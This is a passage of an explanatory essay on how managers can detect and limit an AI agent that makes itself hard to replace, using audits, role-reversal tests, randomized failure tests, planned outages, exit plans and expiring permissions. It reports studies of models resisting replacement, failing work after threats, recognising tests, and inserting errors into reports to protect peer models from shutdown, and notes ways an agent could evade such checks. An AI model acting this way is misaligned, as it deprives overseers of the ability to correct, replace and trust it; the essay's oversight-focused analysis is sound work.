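Switching to another developer's model removes a system that was pursuing dependence on purpose, and the replacement may well not share its aim. But if the dependence came from commercial pressure, a developer competing for the same customers has probably trained its model in much the same way. Keeping engineers who can run operations without the system would help in both cases, though a system that wanted to stay in use would have a reason to make their job harder.

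## How overseers could detect cultivated dependence

The managers of the online shop should start by finding out how much they depend on their agent, which they can do by studying the shop. It is harder to find out whether the agent is deliberately increasing that dependence, because they have to study the agent itself, and it may behave differently when it recognises a test.

### An outside estimate of the replacement cost

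The managers need somebody other than the agent to estimate what replacing it would cost. A consultant or an engineer from another team could do this every quarter, with separate estimates for the lost output, the code nobody has read, the connections to other systems and the missing staff. The change in these estimates over time is more useful than any single total. If the agent's workload has grown by a fifth while its replacement cost has doubled, somebody should find out why.

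The estimate can still be wrong. A consultant who has to ask the agent how the code works may repeat its exaggerations, and a rival vendor has reason to guess low.

### Critical work with no fallback

*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) proposes that financial firms list every AI component their important services rely on. A component is "substitutable" if another model or provider could take over with acceptable effort, "degradable" if people or simpler software could keep a reduced service going, and "irreducible" if nothing could replace it. The share of critical work in the irreducible class directly measures dependence.

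A company can easily underestimate that share. Shelby calls a fallback "fictional" if it exists on paper but the company no longer has the staff or skills to use it. Suppose the shop has written fallbacks for 14 of its 20 critical tasks, but staff have tried only six of them in the past year. The share of critical tasks without a fallback is 30% if the company counts every written fallback, but 70% if it counts only those staff have tried in that time.

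The list will also miss AI tools that nobody reported. In a survey of 3,600 managers at large companies, 31% reported that unapproved tools were in use (Help Net Security, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, 2026). Among companies that had deployed AI quickly, 25% reported losing visibility, control or agent permissions.

Fallbacks can also fail together. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had overlapping outages of two to three hours in early September 2026, according to ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?* A company that planned to switch between two of these providers could have found both unavailable. In the same article, the analyst Johnny Yu says that AI still usually speeds up an application rather than forming a core part of it. Many companies may therefore have little irreducible work so far.

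### What staff can do without the system

The managers have to test engineers' understanding directly, because records of how much each engineer uses the agent are a poor guide to it. *Offloading Score* (2026) measures how much users rely on AI by comparing their work with how it might have gone otherwise. Users who relied on AI more tended to recall less about the system they were working on, but the correlation was only −0.145, so reliance accounted for about 2% of the variation in recall. Some heavy users still understood the system well.

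*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes an oral examination for staff at AI developers. Independent auditors choose a piece of work and study it without telling the people responsible. They then call a meeting at short notice and ask how the work is designed, how it fails and why it changed. Staff may use AI to find and display material, but not to compose their answers. They must also disclose anything they learned only after finishing the work, which discourages cramming. If nobody can explain an important aspect of the work, the company pauses every release that depends on that work.

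The number of audits needed depends on how common the problem is. If a quarter of all projects would fail, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same 17 audits have a 58% chance, and a company would need 90 to reach 99%.

An engineer who can explain a program well may still be slow to repair it, so the shop could also time engineers as they repair one without AI help. Neither the explanation nor the timed repair would show why someone's skill had declined.

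### A handover from the documentation alone

The managers can give a copy of the program and its documentation to another developer's model and, separately, to an engineer who has never seen the program, and ask each to make ten ordinary repairs without consulting the agent or its private notes. The managers record how many repairs each completes, how long they take and what missing information delays them. Customers' orders are not at risk because the work happens on a copy.

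The model may succeed where the engineer fails, because a capable model may work out from the code what the documentation leaves out. Its success would therefore not show that people could take over. An agent that knew which parts the managers would test could document only those parts, so the managers should choose the parts at random after the agent has finished writing. Even then, ten ordinary repairs may not include a job that comes up once a year.

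Bodkin and colleagues consider two months a reasonable time limit in a similar situation, when an expert leaves and the rest of the team has to regain an understanding of an important system.

### A log of requests for more autonomy

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that AI developers keep an up-to-date list of what their systems may do with each level of human approval, including none. The shop could also log how the agent gained each permission, including the request, the reason given, the person who decided, the expiry date and what happened afterwards. Naming the person is worthwhile because 37% of the managers in the survey said AI had confused who owned a decision.

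The managers learn most about the agent's reasons from the requests they refuse. Suppose the agent asks for wider access ten times, each time warning that work will fail without it. The managers refuse all ten requests, and the work fails in two of those cases. The other eight warnings were wrong, unless staff found ways around the missing access without telling the managers. If the managers had granted all ten requests, they would not know whether any warning was right.

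Overseers could refuse a few low-risk requests for autonomy at random to keep the log informative. If they refuse only the requests that seem least important, the agent's warnings will look less accurate than they are. The log also omits autonomy the agent gained without a request, such as when a user switches off approval prompts. Comparing the log with the agent's full list of permissions should reveal these gaps.

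### RAND's measure of lost human agency

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, offer a more general measure, based on who has the power to decide. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a question by agreeing, and a decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. They propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

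Suppose an engineer and a manager at the shop must both approve any change to the payment code. These two people form the only minimal coalition. The shop then allows an AI reviewer's approval to replace the engineer's, and later allows the agent to stand in for the manager on urgent repairs. Those repairs now have four minimal coalitions, one of which, the reviewer and the agent, has no human members. Each exception may have been sensible, but together they let two AI systems make urgent repairs to the payment code without human approval.

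Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways in which people lose agency. Companies can remove people from decisions, AI systems can join the groups that decide, or AI systems can influence which options reach people. In the end state of their model, a single minimal coalition makes every decision. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations track the human share of these coalitions over time and assess whether they could return decisions to people.

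A manager who approves everything still counts as a member of a coalition, so the measure can overstate how much people decide. Control over the options is also hard to observe, because people never see the options that were left out. In his interview with RAND, Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how wide the system's authority is. These trends can have innocent causes, since people have less reason to override advice that is getting better. He said in June 2026 that he and his colleagues were developing "agency audits" to assess how each new model might affect human decision-making. None of these methods would establish whether a system had encouraged people's loss of control over decisions.

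### Role reversal as a check on advice

When the managers ask their agent about its own removal, they can repeat the question in versions where the agent has nothing at stake or would gain from the switch. Migliarini and colleagues based their benchmark on this idea. People can reasonably disagree about how much better a new system must be to justify a switch, but the answer should not depend on which system is giving the advice.

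The managers first ask the agent what would break if they replaced it. In a new session with no memory of the first, they remove the names from the documents and ask the model for an outsider's opinion on the same replacement. In a third session, they tell the model that it is the candidate to replace the agent and ask what would break if it did.

Suppose the agent predicts a five-week stoppage when it answers as the current system, one week as the outsider and four days as the candidate. An engineer should check every delay that appears only in the first answer. The managers should not simply accept the lowest figure, because a candidate has a reason to understate the difficulty.

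The comparison is fair only if every session has the same information. The agent may know about an undocumented manual repair, so a warning that only it gave could still be true. The managers should verify the repair, add it to the documentation and ask again. They should also vary the wording of the question and repeat each version several times. Migliarini and colleagues used 55 different final questions so that one oddly worded prompt could not determine the result.

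A model can pass this check without giving good advice. It may defer to any rival, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly did, or exaggerate the drawbacks of every change, whichever role it plays. Some small models scored well only because they did not understand that "your model" referred to them. Migliarini and colleagues warn developers against training models to lower the score, because this would hide the misaligned behaviour without removing its cause.

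### A test for failures that follow restrictions

Role reversal tests the agent's advice, but the managers may also suspect that its work gets worse when they restrict it. They can test this by leaving its permissions alone and changing only whether the agent expects restrictions. This is better than cutting its permissions and counting failures, since an agent with fewer tools will probably fail more often anyway.

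The managers divide similar tasks at random into two equal groups. Before each task in one group, they tell the agent that it may be replaced. Before each task in the other, they give it a neutral message of the same length. The results are judged by someone who does not know which message the agent received. If the agent keeps notes between sessions, each group needs its own set, or the agent will learn from its notes that it may be replaced when it works on the neutral group.

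Suppose 4% of tasks fail after the neutral message and 7% after the warning about replacement. The usual test divides the gap by the amount of variation that chance alone would produce:

*z* = (*f*₂ − *f*₁) / √[2*f*(1 − *f*)/*n*]

Here *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the two failure rates, *f* is their average (5.5%) and *n* is the number of tasks in each group. A result is commonly considered statistically significant if *z* is above 1.96.

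| Tasks in each group | Failures after the neutral message | Failures after the warning | *z* | Probability of a gap at least this large by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 16 | 28 | 1.9 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 40 | 70 | 2.9 | 0.3% |

With 400 tasks in each group, the result just misses the standard. That would be poor evidence that the agent is behaving well, because a test of this size would detect a true difference of three points slightly less than half the time. With 1,000 tasks in each group, the test would detect that difference about 84% of the time.

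The managers should choose the number of tasks in advance, because they could otherwise stop as soon as chance pushed *z* past 1.96. Repeating the test also makes false alarms more likely. If they ran it every month for a year on an agent that the message did not affect, they would have a 46% chance of at least one.

#### Rare and well-timed failures

Suppose the agent lets one extra task in every 1,000 fail when it expects to be replaced, raising its failure rate from 4% to 4.1%. The managers would need about 600,000 tasks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But if one of those extra failures was the payment run before a budget review, it could influence the managers more than 30 minor errors.

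The test counts only failures that happen during the task, and it counts them all equally. An agent could evade it by waiting three weeks, or by always leaving the underlying fault in place so that it behaves the same way in both groups. The managers can investigate a badly timed failure, but they can't calculate a rate to compare from a single event.

The test also misses failures that nobody notices. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that errors become harder to detect as AI becomes more capable, because its output looks more convincing.

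#### Innocent causes of the same gap

A significant result would show that the message affected the agent's work, but not why. The news might distract the agent or make it too cautious to finish a task. The agent might also imitate how people in its training data write about losing their jobs. The managers could add a third group of tasks in which the agent gets different bad news, such as that the shop may close a warehouse. If 7% of those tasks failed too, the threat of replacement would probably not be the cause.

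If the managers compare failures before and after a restriction instead of assigning tasks at random, there are more innocent explanations for an increase. They may have imposed the restriction because the work was getting harder, and staff may find more errors because they are looking more carefully. The agent's provider may also have changed the underlying model. Shelby warns that such a change can make a system's answers worse while it still responds on time.

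Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could use their ordinary records to measure the share of AI-produced work that turns out to be defective under each level of oversight. But a company that reviewed its riskiest changes most closely might find more defects in them even if its agent treated all work alike.

### Honest usefulness leaves similar traces

The main objection to these measures is that a very good, honest agent would produce many of the same results. The shop would lose more by replacing it, people would practise less and let fallbacks lapse, the agent would need wider access as its workload grew, and its warnings about removal would often be true.

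Suppose 5% of agents cultivate dependence, and replacement cost rises sharply for 90% of them and 60% of honest agents. A sharp rise should then increase the managers' estimate of the probability that an agent is cultivating dependence from 5% to only about 7%. Adding the shop's other measures would help less than it seems, because an agent's usefulness tends to push them all in the same direction.

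Overseers should act when a system is hard to replace, whatever the reason. Shelby argues that a system can be accurate, fair and well supervised and still be a serious liability if an important service cannot run without it. Even if the shop's agent were honest, the shop would need a fallback during a provider's outage.

This is a good reason to pay for a fallback, but a weak reason to remove a useful agent or accuse it of wrongdoing. Before doing either, the managers would need evidence that an honest agent would be unlikely to produce, such as warnings that disappear when the roles are reversed, or documentation gaps mostly in the parts a successor would need.

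Overseers can also ask the agent to make itself easier to replace and see how it responds. Suppose they ask it to simplify its code and complete its notes, and an outside engineer expects this to cut the work of replacing it from 100 engineer-months to 60. If the work barely decreases, or increases somewhere else, they have more reason to suspect that the agent is cultivating dependence, though it may just be bad at writing documentation.

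### Systems that recognise tests

A good result is less reassuring if the agent recognized that it was being tested. In tests by Migliarini and colleagues, one model suspected a trick, noted that "if I'm the incumbent, I might be biased to stay", and recommended further evaluation as the safe answer.

Measures of the shop are less exposed to this problem. Recognising that an audit is under way does not let an agent make an engineer understand a program, though the agent could prepare her for the questions if it knew them. Role reversal and the failure test are much more exposed because they depend on how the agent behaves while the managers are watching.

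The managers can make those tests harder to recognise by using real tasks and decisions, and by keeping the plans out of files the agent reads, but this would still not expose every agent. The prompts in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* include a description of an assistant that opposes its replacement specifically when nobody is monitoring it. Such an agent would pass any test it recognised, so the managers should treat a pass as weaker evidence than a failure.

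### Overseers who do not want to know

All these measures require overseers willing to accept unwelcome findings. A manager who championed the agent may not want to learn that the shop cannot run without it, and a team with a deadline may not want an audit that could stop its release. Chan and colleagues point out that an organisation able to oversee its systems may still not do so, because of cost or negligence. They also expect some companies to publish favourable results and omit weak ones.

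In the survey, 87% of managers said AI projects needed faster authorisation to keep their companies competitive. Of those, 91% also said their companies needed more effective ways to approve, monitor and control AI. They may well want both, but a company under competitive pressure will probably notice the harm from slow approval sooner than the harm from a weak check.

Asking users whether they are satisfied could make matters worse. Anthropic studied conversations in which Claude might have undermined people's ability to judge and act for themselves, mostly ones in which users sought its guidance on personal decisions. Users tended to rate these conversations favourably at the time, but poorly when they seemed to have acted on what Claude told them. Staff at the shop might likewise praise the agent until they had to work without it.

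Bodkin and colleagues try to make the audits hard to evade. Their auditors are independent of the team, and a failed audit should not count against anyone in a performance review, so staff have less reason to hide what they do not know. If the meeting is not held in time, the auditors record the work as "Unable to Assess", and the company must hold back everything that depends on that work until the meeting happens.

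## Backups, conditions and practice withdrawals

The managers of the online shop can make their agent easier to remove without first proving that it deliberately made itself hard to remove. They could keep a second agent ready, keep their engineers in practice, limit what the current agent builds, switch it off now and then, write down how they would replace it, and let its permissions expire. All of these cost money even in years when nothing goes wrong.

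### What a fallback is worth

For the payments company described earlier, a suspicion of 10% meant $20 million in expected harm from keeping its system. Suppose replacing the system would cost $30 million without a fallback and $8 million with one. Under the keep-or-replace rule, the company without a fallback keeps the system and accepts the $20 million in expected harm. With a fallback, it replaces the system for $8 million and is $12 million better off. If suspicion this serious arises in 30% of years, the fallback saves an average of $3.6 million a year, before subtracting the cost of maintaining it.

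The fallback lowers the replacement cost by $22 million, but the company can't count all of that as a saving, because without the fallback it would never have paid the $30 million. In general, the average yearly saving is

*q* × [min(*H*, *R*₀) − min(*H*, *R*₁)]

where *q* is the share of years in which serious suspicion arises, *H* is the expected harm from keeping the system, and *R*₀ and *R*₁ are the replacement costs without and with the fallback. Each "min" takes the smaller of two figures, since the company chooses the cheaper option.

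| Expected harm from keeping the system | Without a fallback | With a fallback | Average saving per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | Keep it, losing $5 million | Keep it, losing $5 million | $0 |
| $20 million | Keep it, losing $20 million | Replace it for $8 million | $3.6 million |
| $40 million | Replace it for $30 million | Replace it for $8 million | $6.6 million |

This sum omits the company's regained bargaining power. With the fallback, the company already prefers to replace the system, so the system can no longer exploit the $10 million margin from its high replacement cost. If the system would otherwise have gained half of that margin in extra freedom, keeping it would have cost the company $25 million. The fallback would then save $17 million each time, or $5.1 million a year on average.

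The company can also act on weaker suspicions, because the highest level of suspicion it should tolerate falls from 15% to 4%. The same fallback lets payments continue during an ordinary outage.

Other omissions make the fallback look better than it is. If the switch failed, the company would have spent $8 million and still have the suspect system, for a total loss of $28 million. A 30% chance of failure halves the yearly saving to $1.8 million, and a 60% chance eliminates it. The result is the same if the switch works but the new system is harmful in the same way as the old one.

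### A second supplier or model

A second AI system makes the first easier to replace and gives the overseer less reason to fear losing it. It is less helpful against warnings, because the managers still need to know whether the second system could run the shop. They would pay for two subscriptions, connections that both systems can use, and the time staff spend learning both. The arrangement fails if both suppliers have outages at once, as three AI developers did in September 2026.

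Suppliers sometimes have a reason to make it easier for customers to leave. *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment* (Joseph Farrell and Nancy Gallini, 1988) studies the only seller of a new product that customers must pay to set up. Once customers have paid for setup, the seller can raise its price, and customers who foresee this may not buy at all. The seller can therefore profit by committing in advance to later competition.

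Suppose a customer would pay up to $10 million a year for a two-year service that costs $6 million to set up. In the second year, the seller can charge the full $10 million. The customer will therefore pay at most $4 million in the first, and the seller can simply offer that as an introductory price. If setup costs $12 million instead, the seller would have to pay the customer $2 million to sign up, and some people would take the money and leave. But if it licenses a rival, and competition holds the second year's price to $5 million, it can charge $3 million in the first year and still make the sale. (The figures are made up, but they match Farrell and Gallini's finding that the commitment helps when setup costs are large and is usually unnecessary when they are small.)

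An AI developer could make a similar commitment by letting other companies run its model. That would protect customers against a price rise or a dispute with the developer, like the one that led the Pentagon to look for other suppliers. But every supplier would be running the same model, so customers would still be exposed if it were misaligned, and an overseer who distrusts it needs a different model.

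The buyer itself can also be the second source. *Strategic bi-sourcing* (Beladi and Mukherjee, 2008) shows that a manufacturer may gain by making some of a component in-house, even when the outside supplier could make it more cheaply, because doing so helps bring down the supplier's price. By this reasoning, the shop could recover some of what it spends on repairs by hand through a better deal from the agent's vendor.

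### Whether two AI systems fail independently

A second model is most useful if it does not share the first one's faults. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether models share faults, using multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
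|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Choosing models from different companies reduced shared errors only slightly. After Kim and colleagues adjusted for accuracy, two models from the same company shared wrong answers about two percentage points more often than other pairs on Helm, and about seven points more often on Hugging Face. More accurate models shared more errors, even when their companies and designs differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Two companies seeking the best available backup may therefore end up with models that make similar mistakes.

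Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each employer used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the rankings had been independent, the figure would have been 0.3%.

More recent models show the same pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly. An overseer can therefore still use disagreement between models to decide which answers a person should check.

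If the second model takes over the work, a mistake both models make leaves the shop no worse off than before, but if it checks the first model, it will tend to approve mistakes it would have made itself. When Kim and colleagues used models to mark other models' answers, the markers overrated less accurate models for this reason, especially those from their own company.

None of these tests measured whether models share aims. Two models that misread the same law won't necessarily both leave gaps in their notes. They might if their developers trained them on similar scores, but exam questions can't show whether they would.

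#### Models that protect other models

Two models could also fail together if one protected the other, as every model tested in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* sometimes did. The researchers told each of eight models about its past dealings with another model, then gave it work that could lead to the other's shutdown. Without being asked, the models protected the other model in ways such as deliberately putting errors into their reports, even for a model they recognised as uncooperative. They did this more often for models that had cooperated with them, with rates as high as 99%.

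*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication on five of the eight models, confirmed the direction of the effect but not its size. The results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within ten percentage points of the original results, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original researchers also got different results when they ran Gemini again, possibly because the model had changed.

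The replication then replaced the other AI system with a human employee who would lose their job after a low mark. The four models tested this way protected the person about as much as the AI system. This is evidence against a special loyalty among AI systems. The experiment did not establish what does cause the behaviour, but a false report is a problem for an overseer whatever the motive.

Models also differ. Yang sorted the behaviour of four models into three types: overriding the shutdown, openly refusing to take part, and complying fully. An overseer could test several candidates and choose one that complies. An open refusal does less damage than a false report, because the overseer knows to ask somebody else.

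The shop's managers should therefore avoid asking the backup whether to retire the agent, especially if the two have worked together. They can keep the backup in use by giving it separate work. A backup might also be too ready to recommend retiring the agent, since it stands to gain the agent's job. Grok 4 Fast recommended itself almost every time it played the candidate. In the replication's scenarios, the model writing the report was not in line to replace the other, so they do not show which tendency would be stronger.

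### Staff who can still do the work

If engineers can run the shop without the agent, the agent is easier to remove, and the engineers can also check its warnings. They are the only fallback that still works if the managers come to doubt every available model.

Keeping the engineers in practice reduces output. Suppose the shop's ten engineers produce twice as much with the agent as without it, and they work without it one day in every 20. On each of those days, they lose as much output as ten engineers produce without the agent, which is worth about $7,500. That comes to $90,000 a year.

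Practice fails if the engineers choose easy jobs they already know, or if the few who practise then leave. No one seems to know how much practice is enough. The Norwegian doctors who kept their skills still did every examination themselves, which is far more practice than one day a month.

European financial law sets a lower standard. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773* (2024) requires banks and other financial firms to keep enough skill and knowledge in-house to oversee their critical technology suppliers effectively, which a firm can do without being able to do the suppliers' work itself.

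### Limits on what the system builds

Shleifer and Vishny end their paper on entrenched managers with remedies. They expect firms to rely on simple rules, because boards find it hard to judge each investment accurately. Head offices often give a division a fixed budget, or approve only projects that promise a return well above the cost of capital. Such rules also spare the head office from lobbying over each project, in which division managers may distort the figures. And they slow spending, so the head office can see how a manager performs before it trusts him with more.

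Rules like these also block some good projects. In the worked example, a budget of 121 would have raised the firm's value from 19 to 99 under the manager who cared least about that value. But if his ability had been 14 instead of 10, the best investment would have been 196, making the firm worth 196, and the same budget would have limited its value to 187.

The shop could limit how much custom code the agent may write each month, and let it build its own tool only where an engineer agrees that no standard product would do. This would make the agent easier to replace. It would also weaken the agent's warnings, since there would be fewer parts that only the agent understands. The limit fails if the agent can easily meet it without making the program simpler, for example by writing less but denser code. Standard products can also make the shop dependent on the companies that sell them.

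Shleifer and Vishny also advise boards to choose a manager whose own aims will lead him to good investments. Similarly, before adopting an agent, the shop's managers could have several models build the same small program and see which model's code an outsider can take over most easily.

Their last remedy, job security or generous severance pay, gives a manager less reason to entrench himself, but it is the hardest to apply to an AI system. Some models resisted replacement less when told that their successor was a further-trained version of themselves, so reassurance may have some effect. But a system promised a permanent place would already have much of what it could gain by becoming indispensable, and its overseers would have given up their freedom to replace it.

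### Planned outages

Google sometimes deliberately switches off Chubby, a service that helps programs on many computers agree on which of them may use a shared resource. Chubby failed so rarely that teams building other services began to assume it never would, and their services broke when it did. If Chubby has been more reliable than promised during a quarter, engineers now take it offline for a while. Teams that have come to rely on it too heavily find out soon afterwards.

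Google's *Service Level Objectives* explains that users build on the performance they actually get, whatever the provider has promised. Among the ways to prevent this, it recommends occasional planned outages and slowing some requests. The shop could also use slowing, the milder of the two, by holding the agent to a steady pace so that staff don't plan around a speed they might lose.

Planned outages are the best test of the agent's warnings about what would happen without it. If it has said that orders will stop within a day, the managers can switch it off for a day and see whether they do. Outages also get the managers used to working without the agent, which may make them less reluctant to restrict it. If all ten engineers practise on the same day, that day can double as a planned outage, and the only further cost is any orders the shop loses.

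The comparison with Chubby is imperfect, because a day without the agent tests much less than a permanent removal. A short outage exposes only the jobs that fail at once. The shop might get through a day easily but be in trouble a month into a permanent removal, when the first unfamiliar bug appeared. Chubby also cannot prepare for an outage, while an agent that knew the date could finish its work early or leave some undone. The managers should keep the date out of the agent's files and check what it left behind.

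### Written exit plans

The European Union's *DORA regulation* (Digital Operational Resilience Act, 2022) requires financial firms to plan how they would leave suppliers of digital services that support critical or important functions. Those services could include an AI model. A firm must be able to leave without disrupting its business, breaking its legal duties or giving its clients a worse service. It must identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and its data to another supplier or back in-house.

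The law also makes firms decide in advance what would justify leaving. A firm must be able to end the contract in any of these cases:

- the supplier seriously breaches the law or the contract;
- monitoring reveals something that could change how well the service performs;
- the supplier proves to have weaknesses in how it manages risk, particularly in protecting data;
- the financial regulator can no longer supervise the firm effectively because of the contract.

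A list like this would most help the shop's managers resist the agent's warnings and their own reluctance, because they would write it before either had influenced them. A suitable entry would be "Changes to the payment code that nobody can explain within a week."

An exit plan takes little effort to write and somewhat more to test, and it can be worthless. RegTech Analyst's *How DORA redefines ICT exit planning for financial firms* relays a complaint from the company Copla that many firms think a right to terminate and a notice period are enough. These firms may find that they are wrong when they test the plan on a critical function. To prevent inadequate plans, the European Commission's rules require firms to have a plan for each contract and to review and test it periodically. The plan must be "realistic, feasible, based on plausible scenarios and reasonable assumptions".

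One part of the European approach does not suit a system that might be misaligned. A recital to DORA recommends transition periods in which the old supplier keeps providing the service while the firm moves to a new one. That is sensible when a supplier is going bankrupt, but if the shop's managers suspect their agent of doing harm, a transition period gives it more time to do so. They need a plan for switching the agent off the same day as well as one for an orderly departure.

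### Permissions that expire

The shop's managers approved wider access for an urgent repair. If they had set an end date, the access would have lapsed unless somebody renewed it, and anyone who wanted it to continue would have had to argue for that.

A useful permission has conditions set in advance, much as Ladwig advises patrons to ask for measurable results by a fixed date. Managers might give the agent access to the payment code for 90 days and renew it only if an engineer could explain every change made in that time and the shop had run for a day without the agent. Under that last condition, the agent could keep its autonomy only while it remained replaceable. This would give a system that wanted more freedom a reason to write clear notes, but one that wanted only to stay in use might accept fewer permissions and go on making itself hard to remove.

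Making permissions expire mainly weakens the tactic of counting on the overseer's reluctance to withdraw them. It also takes staff time. If the shop had 40 such permissions and spent two hours reviewing each one every quarter, the reviews would take 320 hours a year, or about $30,000 of an engineer's time. Some permissions would also lapse while people still needed them, and work would stop until somebody noticed.

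Making permissions expire fails when renewal becomes a habit, as it did with Reagan's certifications of El Salvador. It helps if the person who renews a permission does not depend on the work it allows. Expiry also fails without a fallback, because managers who cannot operate for a day without the agent will renew its permissions whether or not it has met the conditions.

No one seems to have published a trial of this kind of automatic expiry for AI systems. The case for it comes from related practices, such as *Soei*'s automatic demotions and the slower spending that Shleifer and Vishny recommend.

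### Whether the measures are worth their cost

A company that pays for these measures competes with companies that don't. At the shop, practice days would cost $90,000 a year and permission reviews $30,000. Keeping a second agent connected and tested might cost another $30,000, for a total of $150,000. Suppose the measures cut the cost of replacing the agent from $900,000 to $300,000, and the managers' suspicion reaches 5% in 30% of years. In those years, the expected harm from keeping the agent would be $1 million, so the managers would replace it at either cost, and the measures would save an average of $180,000 a year. If suspicion reached that level in only 10% of years, the measures would save an average of $60,000 a year, far less than the $150,000 they cost. Nobody has measured how often managers become that suspicious.

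So a small company may do better to back up only the work it cannot stop, such as taking payments. The payments company can justify spending much more, since its fallback would save $3.6 million a year. An industry-wide law also makes the cost less of a handicap, because competitors have to pay it too. DORA is such a law for finance, and its requirements vary with each firm's size and complexity.

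Backups also become less reliable when nobody uses them. Staff forget the procedure, passwords expire, and the program changes until the second agent no longer works with it. Suppose the chance that the payments company's fallback still works falls by 3% each month. After a year without a test, it would fail about 30% of the time, which cuts its value to $1.8 million a year. If the company had tested and repaired it three months earlier, it would fail about 9% of the time and be worth $3.1 million a year. The company could also give the backup a small share of the real work every day, so that somebody would notice a fault within hours.

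People may also supervise the main system less carefully because they know they have a backup, much like the free-riding that Elias reported in Afghanistan. A harmful system could lose the payments company $200 million, so the fallback's whole saving would disappear if carelessness raised the yearly chance of that loss by 1.8 percentage points. A fallback makes a system cheaper to remove but doesn't reduce the harm the system does before it is removed. The company should therefore budget for reviewing the system's work as if there were no fallback. Practice days may also help, since people who have recently done the work themselves are better able to spot a strange change.

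The remaining objection is that a threat to withdraw means nothing if the overseer never carries it out, as Ladwig's account of El Salvador suggests. But an overseer with a working fallback has less need to sound determined. The payments company would lose $20 million by keeping the suspect system and $8 million by replacing it, so anyone who knew those figures would expect it to replace the system. The company can also routinely make small withdrawals, by letting a permission lapse when the system misses a condition or by keeping the system switched off a day longer than planned. It is unclear whether an AI system would respond to such threats, but these withdrawals would at least give managers some practice in saying no to the system before they had to in an emergency.
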